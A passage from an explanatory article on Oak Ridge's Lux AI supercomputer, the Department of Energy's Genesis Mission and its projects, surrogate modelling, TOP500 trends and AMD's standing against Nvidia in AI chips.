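- technical data on weapons and other military equipment, which come under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)
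- health information that can identify a patient

Until then, a hospital could not use Lux to train a model on patient records unless it first removed everything that might identify the patients. Lux's current security rules don't allow classified work, and the stricter level wouldn't either, although Electronics360 lists classified projects among the purposes of Lux and Discovery.

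## The research Lux is meant for

Half of the time on Lux goes to the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme to speed up research with AI, supercomputers and laboratory data. President Donald Trump started it with an executive order in November 2025. Biefeldt (2025) reported in *ORNL confirmed to play major role in federal 'Genesis Mission'* that the goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The White House compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

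Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the programme. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the department will use its laboratories' supercomputers to train scientific foundation models, large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks. It also wants to use AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a job on their own, to test hypotheses and automate routine work.

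The department already has some of the world's fastest machines for simulation. Gil argued in Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) that the department needs "a new generation of AI supercomputers" to complement them. Lux fits that description well because it has fast low-precision arithmetic and a link to Frontier's storage.

### Money and projects

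The department announced its first funding in December 2025, $320 million for AI in science, most of it for national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, spoke of more than $5 billion in federal commitments (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*).

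Only a small part of that pays for the research projects the department announced the same week. AIP listed several sources of money:

- The Department of Energy is providing over $250 million for the research awards.
- The Department of Defense expects to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion later.
- Members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, a group of companies, universities and laboratories, are contributing over $800 million.

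The two departments' sums total about $1.75 billion, a little over a third of the $5 billion. The consortium's contributions are not federal money, and some are not cash. Google offered $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits, and Microsoft offered $40 million in credits and $20 million for engineering and support. Companies set the price of their own credits, so providing them may cost far less than their stated value.

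The department chose the projects from an open call. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said the response was about two and a half times the department's previous record. The winners included teams from all 50 states, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects and national laboratories lead 87, according to TechNews' *美國能源部 Genesis Mission 首批獲選 278 項計畫出爐，AI 加速能源與國安科研突破* (2026). Companies and others lead the remaining 23.

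The 278 projects share $250 million, an average of about $900,000 each, which is enough to pay a few researchers for a year or two. ORNL says each project aims to find promising approaches and lay a foundation for later investment.

In October the department added 18 awards and reported a first-year total of 297 projects. (278 and 18 make 296, so one project must have joined some other way.) If all 297 shared the Genesis half of Lux equally, each would get about 5,900 node-hours a year, equivalent to using the whole machine for half a day. In practice some projects will need far more, and others won't use Lux at all.

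The Department of Energy's October announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), also shows that "SI" on Oak Ridge's pages about Lux stands for "Super Intelligence". AI researchers usually reserve that term for a system far better than people at nearly everything, but the department seems to use it for scientific AI in general.

### The American Science Cloud

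The American Science Cloud connects the computers, experiments, data and networks of the department's 17 national laboratories. It is supposed to make work easier for a scientist who, for example, collects data at one laboratory, has computing time at a second and needs a model from a third. ORNL's *The Genesis Mission* calls it the cornerstone of the programme.

ORNL describes the cloud as "federated". In a federated system, each laboratory keeps running its own machines, and shared software lets users find data and start programs across all of them. For example, a team at an X-ray source in another state could use a model on Lux to check its images while the sample was still in place.

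This research only works if the data arrives in time. Moving 100 terabytes takes about 33 minutes at 400 gigabits per second, but 22 hours at 10 gigabits per second. Many such transfers also have to share the same cables. Mariam Kiran leads an Oak Ridge project to coordinate this traffic, including traffic from AI agents that may request data at any hour.

AMD says that Lux will support the cloud. Access rules could be a harder problem than bandwidth, because Lux and the laboratory with the X-ray source may have different security levels, and neither can simply accept the other's users.

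### Fusion

Amir names nuclear fusion and weather prediction as uses of Lux. Oak Ridge leads nine Genesis projects, several of them in these two fields, and contributes to 32 more. The lab announced the projects in July without saying which computers each would use, so they are only a guide to the kind of work Lux is meant for, and some may run on other machines.

Katarzyna Borowiec leads a project on the design of fusion power plants. A fusion plant heats hydrogen into a plasma, a gas of charged particles, which most designs hold in place with magnets. Designers have to calculate how the plasma behaves, how much heat reaches the walls, where the neutrons go and whether the structure can bear the forces. These calculations depend on each other. For instance, stronger magnets allow a smaller machine, but the heat and neutrons then hit a smaller wall.

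A detailed simulation of one design can take a supercomputer hours or days, so engineers can't simulate every combination. An AI model can learn from a limited number of simulations and estimate the results for the rest. Borowiec's platform will also cover robots, which have to replace worn parts because neutrons make the inside of a fusion plant radioactive. A design that otherwise performs well is useless if a robot arm can't reach those parts.

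Ying Yang leads a project on alloys for the plant's structure. The way a manufacturer heats, cools and rolls an alloy determines its microstructure, the arrangement of tiny crystals inside it. The microstructure affects how strong the alloy is and how well it withstands neutrons. Yang's team wants a model that links processing, microstructure and these properties. It would replace some of the trial and error in which metallurgists make a sample, test it and adjust the recipe.

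Data is scarce because no existing facility can expose an alloy to as many fusion neutrons as a power plant would over its lifetime. The model therefore has to combine experiments at lower doses with simulations of how neutrons displace atoms. Frontier would be suited to running the simulations and Lux to training the model on the results.

### Weather and water

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and calculates, in short time steps, how air, heat and moisture move between them. In the simplest schemes, each step has to be short enough that air doesn't skip a cell. With cells 10 km wide and a jet stream of 100 metres per second, a step can last at most 100 seconds, so a ten-day forecast takes at least 8,640 steps. Halving the width of the cells requires four times as many columns and twice as many steps, or about eight times as much computation.

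During training, an AI weather model adjusts its parameters until it can predict one past weather map from an earlier one, typically from six hours before. To forecast further ahead, it uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so a ten-day forecast takes only 40 steps. Once trained, it is much faster than a conventional model because it doesn't solve the equations of motion.

A machine like Lux helps with the training. A global map with 10 km cells has about 5 million columns. With 100 numbers per column, such as wind and temperature at various heights, and two bytes per number, each map takes up about 1 GB. Forty years of hourly maps would take up about 360 TB, as much as the flash storage of 15 Lux servers can hold. By the 16-byte rule, training a model with 10 billion parameters also takes 160 GB of memory, not counting intermediate results. That fits on a single Lux GPU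 but not on one of Frontier's.

Oak Ridge already has experience with such models. OLCF (2025) reports that training on Frontier made AI weather forecasts faster and more precise in the ORBIT-2 project. The project was a finalist for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing.

The Genesis projects at Oak Ridge are mostly about water after it has fallen as rain. Dali Wang's team will forecast streamflow, water supply and river temperature from weeks to years ahead for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The company needs to know how much water will reach its dams. Its thermal power plants use river water for cooling and may have to reduce output when the river is too warm. Dan Lu leads a related project, a foundation model for surface water and groundwater across the continental United States.

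A model trained only on past measurements has difficulty forecasting a year ahead, because forty years of measurements contain only forty winters. A climate simulation can produce a thousand artificial winters to train on, but the model also learns the simulation's errors, so researchers usually correct it afterwards with real measurements.

### Other fields

Oak Ridge's remaining four projects show how broadly the department interprets AI for science:

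- Stephen DeWitt's team is building Pipit, a "foundation model factory" that would produce custom models for materials and manufacturing companies.
- Xin Gu's project will predict where to find underground deposits of rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.
- Benjamin Sulman will model chemical and biological processes in soil. ORNL's *AI-driven projects for national scientific challenges* connects this work to critical minerals too.
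- Prasanna Date will analyse scientific data with neuromorphic computing, which imitates the way nerve cells send brief pulses and can use much less energy than a GPU.

Date is trying to do without machines like Lux, at least for some tasks. Gu's project may need little of Lux's speed, because drilling data is sparse and a good prediction could depend more on geology than on computing power.

In July, the White House also announced national challenges for the programme, including finding the causes of chronic disease, detecting biological threats early, making the power grid more reliable and designing weapons faster. Lux's security rules exclude some of this work, such as classified weapons design.

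### Replacing a simulation with a model

Many of these projects rely on a surrogate, an AI model that imitates a simulation. OLCF suggests that a team can produce the training data on Frontier and train the surrogate on Lux. A simplified example from fusion shows how a surrogate helps the team and where it can go wrong.

Suppose engineers want to know how much heat would leak out of the plasma in each of a million designs. Turbulence carries heat from the hot centre to the cooler edge, and a detailed simulation calculates this flow for one set of conditions. If each simulation uses ten Frontier nodes for ten hours, or 100 node-hours, simulating every design would take 100 million node-hours, which is more than 14 months on the whole of Frontier.

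With a surrogate, the work has three stages.

1. The team simulates 2,000 well-chosen designs on Frontier. This takes 200,000 node-hours, about 21 hours on the whole machine. If each simulation saves 5 terabytes, the output is 10 petabytes.
2. The team copies the output to Lux's servers, about 20 terabytes to each, and trains the model. Assume this takes 1,000 node-hours.
3. The model estimates the heat flow for all million designs. At 10 milliseconds each, one GPU finishes in under three hours.

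One estimate takes 10 milliseconds instead of ten hours, which makes the model 3.6 million times as fast as the simulation. But the project as a whole uses about 201,000 node-hours instead of 100 million, a saving of a factor of about 500 if a node-hour on Lux counts the same as one on Frontier. The 2,000 simulations use nearly all of those 201,000 node-hours. If the engineers had only 2,000 designs to compare, the surrogate would save no computing time.

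The errors depend on which designs the team simulated. Turbulence in a plasma is weak until the temperature falls steeply enough from the centre to the edge, and then it grows quickly. Say the heat flow is zero up to a temperature gradient of 4, in arbitrary units, and rises by 3 for each unit above that. If all 2,000 training designs have gradients between 5 and 8, a simple model will learn the rule "three times the gradient, minus 12", which fits the training data perfectly.

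| Gradient | Heat flow in the simulation | Heat flow from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | −6 |

For gradients of 2 and 3, the model predicts that heat flows from the cool edge into the hot centre, which is physically impossible. The team wouldn't notice this by testing the model on other designs from its training range, because it makes no mistakes there. A neural network can learn much more complicated curves than a straight line, but it can't learn a threshold that never appears in its data.

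In this example, the impossible result reveals the error. A wrong answer that looks reasonable is more dangerous. An optimiser increases this risk because it searches for the design with the best predicted performance, and will often find one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it.

A common safeguard is to train several models with different random starting values. Their predictions tend to differ most where they have little data, although they can all be wrong in the same way. The team can then simulate the designs for which the predictions differ, add the results to the training data and train again. It should also simulate the winning designs before anyone builds them. Each extra simulation reduces the saving, but even with 10,000 of them, simulating everything would take about 80 times as much computing as using the surrogate.

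This back and forth is a good reason to have Lux and Frontier in the same building with the same storage. The method is harder to apply to Yang's alloys because nobody can yet check the model's predictions against a full lifetime of exposure to fusion neutrons, and the simulations of that exposure are also uncertain.

### Evidence for faster research

Lux is too new to judge by its scientific results, so its supporters point to Frontier instead.

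AMD's most striking example is a project on Frontier that cut the analysis of plant images from 168 hours to less than a minute, a speedup of more than 10,000 times. AMD doesn't specify what hardware or method took the original 168 hours, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from AI and how much from using a far larger computer. AMD also mentions a search on Frontier for materials that could produce tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that fusion plants would use as fuel, but gives no figure for the time saved.

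Even a real speedup of 10,000 in one step may do little for the whole project. Suppose the plants take eight weeks to grow and the analysis takes one week. Cutting the analysis to a minute reduces the total from nine weeks to eight, so research goes 12.5 percent faster. In general, if a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The result can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. To make a project twice as fast, AI has to speed up steps that take at least half of the project's time. In Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), Gil predicted that research would become a hundred times as fast. For that, AI would have to speed up steps that take at least 99 percent of the time, including growing plants and testing alloys.

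The formula somewhat understates the benefit of AI because it assumes that scientists keep doing the same experiments. If analysis takes a minute, a biologist can study thousands of plants instead of a few dozen, or stop a failed experiment early. A good surrogate can also pick out the few experiments worth doing, so that most become unnecessary. The department's planned robotic laboratories are meant to shorten the physical steps as well. These effects could be large, but the plant-imaging figure is not evidence for them.

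### Doubts about the targets

Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7.2 percent a year. That is far more modest than a hundredfold acceleration, but success is hard to define. The number of papers per researcher is easy to measure, but AI can raise it without producing more discoveries. Gil told Nextgov that there were many ways to grade the programme, including the creation of frontier models for science. But building such tools doesn't prove that research has become more productive.

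Critics also doubt that the programme can make up for cuts elsewhere. Axios reported that they find the administration's research goals hard to reconcile with its cuts to federal science agencies. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should be part of a larger research portfolio and not a substitute for the work of other agencies. Higher productivity would not necessarily offset the cuts. If funding fell by 20 percent and productivity rose by 10 percent, for example, the country would get 12 percent less research.

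Gil partly agrees with the critics about money. He told Axios that Congress must appropriate more for research and pass a bipartisan law to make the programme last. But he denies that the department is taking money from other research to pay for Genesis, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

*The Genesis Mission*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, defends the programme's high ambition partly because China is matching or overtaking the United States in scientific publications, research facilities and AI for discovery. China's progress is a reason to want faster research, but it doesn't make a doubling any more likely.

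The projects may provide better evidence. ORNL says the teams will rigorously evaluate whether AI speeds up discovery or improves predictions, so the department is funding a test of the assumption behind its target. A convincing test would compare the AI method with the best conventional one on the same problem, and count the time spent on training data, failed runs and checking the answers.

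## What the list leaves out

Only 27 machines joined the TOP500 in November 2026, down from 44 in June and 45 in November 2025. TOP500 calls this the lowest number ever recorded "by a wide margin". New machines used to join the list much faster. The table's figures up to 2024 come from 东方财富网, and its last column shows how long replacing all 500 machines would take at each rate.

| List | New systems | Time to replace the whole list |
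|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 133 | 1.9 years |
| November 2018 | 153 | 1.6 years |
| June 2022 | 39 | 6.4 years |
| November 2024 | 54 | 4.6 years |
| November 2025 | 45 | 5.6 years |
| June 2026 | 44 | 5.7 years |
| November 2026 | 27 | 9.3 years |

The list's combined speed is also growing slowly. It rose 4.4 percent in the six months to November and about 31 percent over the year, or 16 percent without LineShine. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, works out to 41 percent a year. In 2025, The Next Platform estimated that on the old trend the largest machine would have a peak of about 8 exaflops, and a machine would need more than 10 petaflops to make the list. In November 2026, the largest machine's peak was 2.8 exaflops and the threshold for making the list was 2.857 petaflops.

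### Why so few machines joined

The most common explanation is that AI companies are buying the hardware. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, writes that AI data centres "soak up new hardware". According to 翁, the TOP500's organisers similarly told Network World that growth has moved to "AI factories", and from capability systems (built for a few enormous calculations) to capacity systems (built for a large volume of work).

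Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed AI computing power exceeds 15 million H100 equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia GPU from 2022). The amount added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold per year. But this growth doesn't prove that AI demand caused a shortage in another market. Most of the fall in new systems also came too early for AI demand to explain it, since the number had dropped from 153 to 39 by June 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. ServeTheHome thought the pandemic had played a part, but the June 2022 list had fewer new systems than the pandemic lists did. AI demand could still explain much of the recent drop from 44 to 27.

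If AI companies are crowding out the laboratories, prices should be higher and delivery times longer. There is some evidence of this for CPUs. Morgan (2026), in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*, reports that AI agents caused a surge in demand for fast CPUs this year, because agents run programs in isolated environments called sandboxes. CPU makers could sell everything they had at whatever price they chose. A university with a fixed grant would struggle to compete in such a market.

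However, higher prices should make new supercomputers smaller before keeping them off the list. Apart from HANGANG and Lux, the newcomers average about 17 petaflops, six times the performance of the last-placed system. A centre that could afford only two thirds of that performance would still make the list easily. Long delivery delays would explain the drop better, but these reports contain no example of a centre that postponed a machine because it couldn't get the parts.

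In June, Morgan attributed the list's slow growth much more to budgets than to technology. That explanation is at least consistent with the long decline, since it doesn't depend on the AI boom. The Next Platform had pointed out earlier that supercomputer purchases follow funding and upgrade cycles, and that it was unclear how traditional centres would pay for their next machines.

Some laboratories may also be waiting for new chips. AMD's latest CPU generation came out in July, and Nvidia has a new server CPU called Vera. According to 东方财富网's breakdown, none of the November newcomers uses either company's newest CPUs. Of the 20 machines with Nvidia GPUs, 14 use the Blackwell generation and six the older Hopper generation. The promised FP64 speed of Discovery's chip, the MI430X, gives laboratories that run simulations a particular reason to wait.

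This explanation is plausible, but the only evidence for it is timing, and no laboratory has a reason to announce that it is waiting. If centres only postponed their purchases, the number of newcomers on the list should recover in 2027 as the new chips become available. However, the decline began in 2018, so waiting for one generation of chips can't explain it.

### Machines that nobody submits

The long decline fits best with a change in who submits machines. China had 173 machines on the list in November 2021 and has 18 now, according to 东方财富网. The number of industrial machines fell from 258 to 146 over the same period. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) observed that submitters' interest had already been declining for years.

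Of the 28 machines that dropped off the list in November, 17 were industrial and 14 were in China. Of the newcomers, only two were industrial and only one was in China. China must therefore have had 31 machines on the June list and lost nearly half of them in six months. The number of non-industrial machines rose by 15, and they now make up 71 percent of the list, up from 48 percent five years ago.

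Some of the lost machines were cloud and telecom clusters, mostly Chinese, of the kind that Morgan leaves out of the count. To the extent that these clusters inflated the count in 2018, the fall since then overstates the decline of scientific computing. Their departure also raises AMD's share of the list. When a university's new AMD machine replaces a Chinese company's old Intel cluster on the list, AMD's share rises even if no supercomputing centre has switched suppliers.

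China also has large scientific machines that it never submitted. Morgan names OceanLight in Qingdao, with a theoretical peak of about 1.5 exaflops, and Tianhe-3A in Guangzhou, with 2.05. If they reached 64 to 80 percent of their peaks on HPL, as El Capitan and LineShine do, Tianhe-3A would rank third or fourth, OceanLight would rank between fifth and seventh, and Lux would drop from 14th to 16th. LineShine was missing from the list until June, when it appeared at the top.

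American AI companies have different reasons to stay off the list. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes running HPL as a distraction for the owners of private clusters. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, two hours on 100,000 GPUs would cost $400,000, a tiny fraction of what such a cluster costs to build. But engineers also need time to tune the program, and competitors would learn from a submission what hardware the company has. The rank itself matters little to people who use the company's chatbot.

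A large AI cluster might rank embarrassingly low. Nvidia's B300 has so little FP64 hardware that 100,000 of them would have a peak of around 125 petaflops, well below Lux's measured score. Google's AI chips, the TPUs, aren't designed for FP64 arithmetic.

Some companies do submit systems. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) finds entries from Nvidia, Microsoft Azure, SoftBank, the translation company DeepL and several cloud providers. Many of these sell computing time or chips, so a good rank is useful advertising. The entries may cover only part of what a company owns. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, has a core count that corresponds to 14,400 H100 GPUs, and it has become a very poor guide to the size of Microsoft's AI business.

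At the speed per GPU of NHN Cloud's machine, a company could reach the 2.857 petaflops needed to qualify with 86 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, or eleven servers. Many companies must own that many, so the list has few new AI clusters mainly because their owners don't submit them. The shortage of new scientific machines may have a different cause.

### Percentages of 27

Any percentage of the new systems is unstable because there are so few. One machine was 0.7 percent of them in November 2018, 2.3 percent in June 2026 and 3.7 percent in November 2026. A company's share on the November 2026 list could rise or fall by almost four points if one university finished its installation a week late.

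AMD's share of new systems was 41 percent in June and 46 percent, or 13 of 28 machines, in 东方财富网's count. If its chance of being in any new machine had stayed at 41 percent, the expected number would have been 11 or 12, and the actual number would have fallen between 7 and 16 (25 to 57 percent) about 19 times out of 20. It would have been 13 or more about a third of the time.

This calculation is too generous because it treats each machine as a separate decision. HANGANG is one project but has two entries, one for its GPU section with Nvidia chips and one for its CPU section with AMD chips. If its owner had submitted only the GPU section, AMD's share would have been 12 of 27, or 44 percent.

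Combining lists gives a much better estimate of AMD's recent success with the centres that submit. AMD was in 30 or 31 of the 71 systems that joined in 2026 by the official count, or 42 to 44 percent, and one machine changes that figure by only 1.4 points. The estimate still excludes centres that don't submit.

### Lux beside the AI clusters

Lux is small compared with some of the machines the Department of Energy has ordered from Nvidia. In October 2025, the department announced Equinox, with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, and Solstice, with 100,000, at Argonne National Laboratory. Oracle is a partner in both.

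| Machine | Owner or site | GPUs | Compared with Lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | about 4,000 | 1 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 (planned) | 2.5 times |
| Eagle | Microsoft | 14,400 | 3.5 times |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | about 45,000 | 11 times |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 (planned) | 25 times |
| Colossus | xAI | about 200,000 (early 2025) | 49 times |

(The figure for El Capitan follows from its core count. Each of its MI300A chips combines a GPU with a CPU.)

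Nvidia advertised 2,200 exaflops of AI performance for Equinox and Solstice together, or 20 petaflops per GPU. That rate applies to matrices in which half the numbers are zero in a regular pattern, so the chip can skip them. When it can't skip any, a Blackwell GPU does about 10 petaflops in FP4, the same as the MI355X chips in Lux. The two Argonne machines have 27 times as many GPUs as Lux, so together they are about 27 times as fast.

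Where Equinox and Solstice would rank on the TOP500 depends on which Blackwell chip they use. With B200s that performed as well as NHN Cloud's, Equinox would score around 335 petaflops and rank just behind HANGANG, while Solstice would reach about 3.4 exaflops and replace LineShine at the top. With B300s, even the full Solstice system would rank below Lux. Equinox was due in the first half of 2026, but no machine between HANGANG and Lux on the November list matches it.

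Colossus, in Memphis, is one of the company clusters that the TOP500 omits. The size in the table is Epoch AI's figure for early 2025, and AI clusters have been growing so quickly that it now understates the size of the largest ones. Even so, The Next Platform's claim that AI training systems have "many orders of magnitude more computing" than traditional supercomputers overstates the gap between single machines. Colossus had four to five times as many GPUs as El Capitan.

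An H100 does about 2 petaflops in FP8, so Lux, with its 20 exaflops, is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. That is less than 0.1 percent of Epoch AI's estimated total of 15 million H100 equivalents. At the end of 2025, five American cloud companies controlled about 71 percent of the world's AI computing.

If quarterly additions have grown steadily by a factor of 2.5 per year, the latest quarter accounts for about a fifth of everything installed so far, or 3 million H100 equivalents. At that rate, the world adds the equivalent of Lux about every seven hours.

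Nvidia's GPUs on the November 2025 TOP500 list probably make up only a few percent of the world's AI computing. Their combined FP64 peak was about 9.8 exaflops. If they were all H100s, at 67 teraflops each, there would be about 146,000 of them, or 1 percent of the global total. This estimate is too low for machines with B200s, which have more AI speed for the same FP64 speed, but even tripling it would bring the share to only 3 percent.

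### AMD's position in AI chips

AMD's share of about 40 percent of the list therefore mostly reflects CPUs in public research centres. In the AI chip market, AMD is far behind Nvidia. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025, about 12 times the $4.3 billion AMD reported for the quarter that ended in September. This comparison understates Nvidia's lead in accelerators because AMD's figure includes EPYC CPUs.

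Those figures are a year older than the November list, and AMD has grown quickly since. In his August article, Morgan judged that AMD was getting its proportional share of a rapidly expanding market, not taking market share from Nvidia. If so, the ratio won't have changed much.

Lisa Su told investors that AMD's data-centre business would more than double in 2027 and that its server CPU business would grow by more than 70 percent. If CPUs and accelerators each brought in half of the revenue and CPUs grew by exactly 70 percent, accelerators would have to grow by at least 130 percent. Even then, AMD would gain on Nvidia only if Nvidia grew more slowly.

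Most of the expected growth depends on Helios, AMD's first rack-scale system, which it developed with Meta and Microsoft. Rack-scale systems use fast links to connect all the GPUs in a rack, not just the eight in one server, so programs can split a large model across many more GPUs. Nvidia already sold such systems, and Morgan expects AMD to catch up in late 2026. Helios uses the MI455X, a newer chip than the one in Lux.

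AMD has large orders for this generation. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several years, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. Oracle announced an initial cluster of 50,000 GPUs the same month. The GPUs in Lux draw at most about 5.6 megawatts. Even if the whole machine used twice that, 6 gigawatts would power more than 500 of them.

OpenAI's agreement with AMD covers 6 gigawatts of chips, but not all of them have been installed yet. OpenAI also got warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at a cent each. It receives the warrants in stages as it buys more GPUs and AMD's share price rises. AMD is in effect offering a large discount to win an important customer, and its investment in Lux is a much smaller arrangement of the same kind.

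### Do supercomputers help AMD sell AI chips?

AMD's work on chips for national laboratories has arguably led to commercial AI products, and the MI300 generation is the clearest example. AMD built the MI300A in El Capitan from CPU and GPU chiplets, and replaced the CPU chiplets with more GPU chiplets to make the MI300X for AI companies.

AI companies and laboratories with Instinct GPUs also use the same software, ROCm. Frontier and El Capitan gave AMD's engineers tens of thousands of GPUs on which to find ROCm's faults. A company about to spend billions on its first AMD cluster will want evidence that someone has already kept a large one running, and a laboratory's published results can provide it.

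The Next Platform suggested in 2025 that the split between AMD and Nvidia on the TOP500 might be a leading indicator for the whole market. It noted that Nvidia's share of accelerated performance was close to its own estimate of Nvidia's share of revenue. Even if those shares are close for Nvidia, they aren't for AMD, which had nearly three quarters as much accelerated performance as Nvidia but only a twelfth of its data-centre revenue.

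The list has about one accelerated machine with AMD's chips for every seven with Nvidia's. This ratio is closer to AMD's position in AI but still overstates it, and it leaves out Google, Amazon and other companies that design AI chips for their own data centres.

A huge public contract is not enough to make a company a major supplier of AI accelerators. Intel did not become one, even though Aurora gave it about a tenth of the list's accelerated performance. AI companies care about the cost of training and running their models, and about how well PyTorch and similar software work on the chip. Success with a fluid simulation in FP64 is weak evidence on either point. AMD also had no rack-scale system to offer while it was supplying some of the fastest supercomputers in the world.

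AMD also now has separate chips for laboratories (the MI430X) and large AI clusters (the MI455X). The two will share much of their software, so the laboratories' testing should remain useful, but success with one chip will be weaker evidence that the other will succeed.

Lux is a better advertisement for AMD's AI business than Frontier or El Capitan because it uses a commercial AI chip in ordinary servers, and half of its computing time goes to AMD and other paying users. If Arena Physica or another company trains a competitive model there, potential customers will learn more from that than from Lux's rank. They will still have to judge whether results from 4,000 GPUs carry over to systems with 100,000.

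Morgan expects AMD, Nvidia and the cloud companies' own chips to eventually hold about a third of the AI market each, much as AMD, Intel and Arm-based designs now share the CPU market. The forecast has some precedent, since AMD caught up with Intel after many years. But Intel had fallen behind in manufacturing, and customers could move most programs to AMD's CPUs without rewriting them. Nvidia has made no comparable mistake so far, and moving programs from Nvidia's CUDA to AMD's ROCm still takes work.
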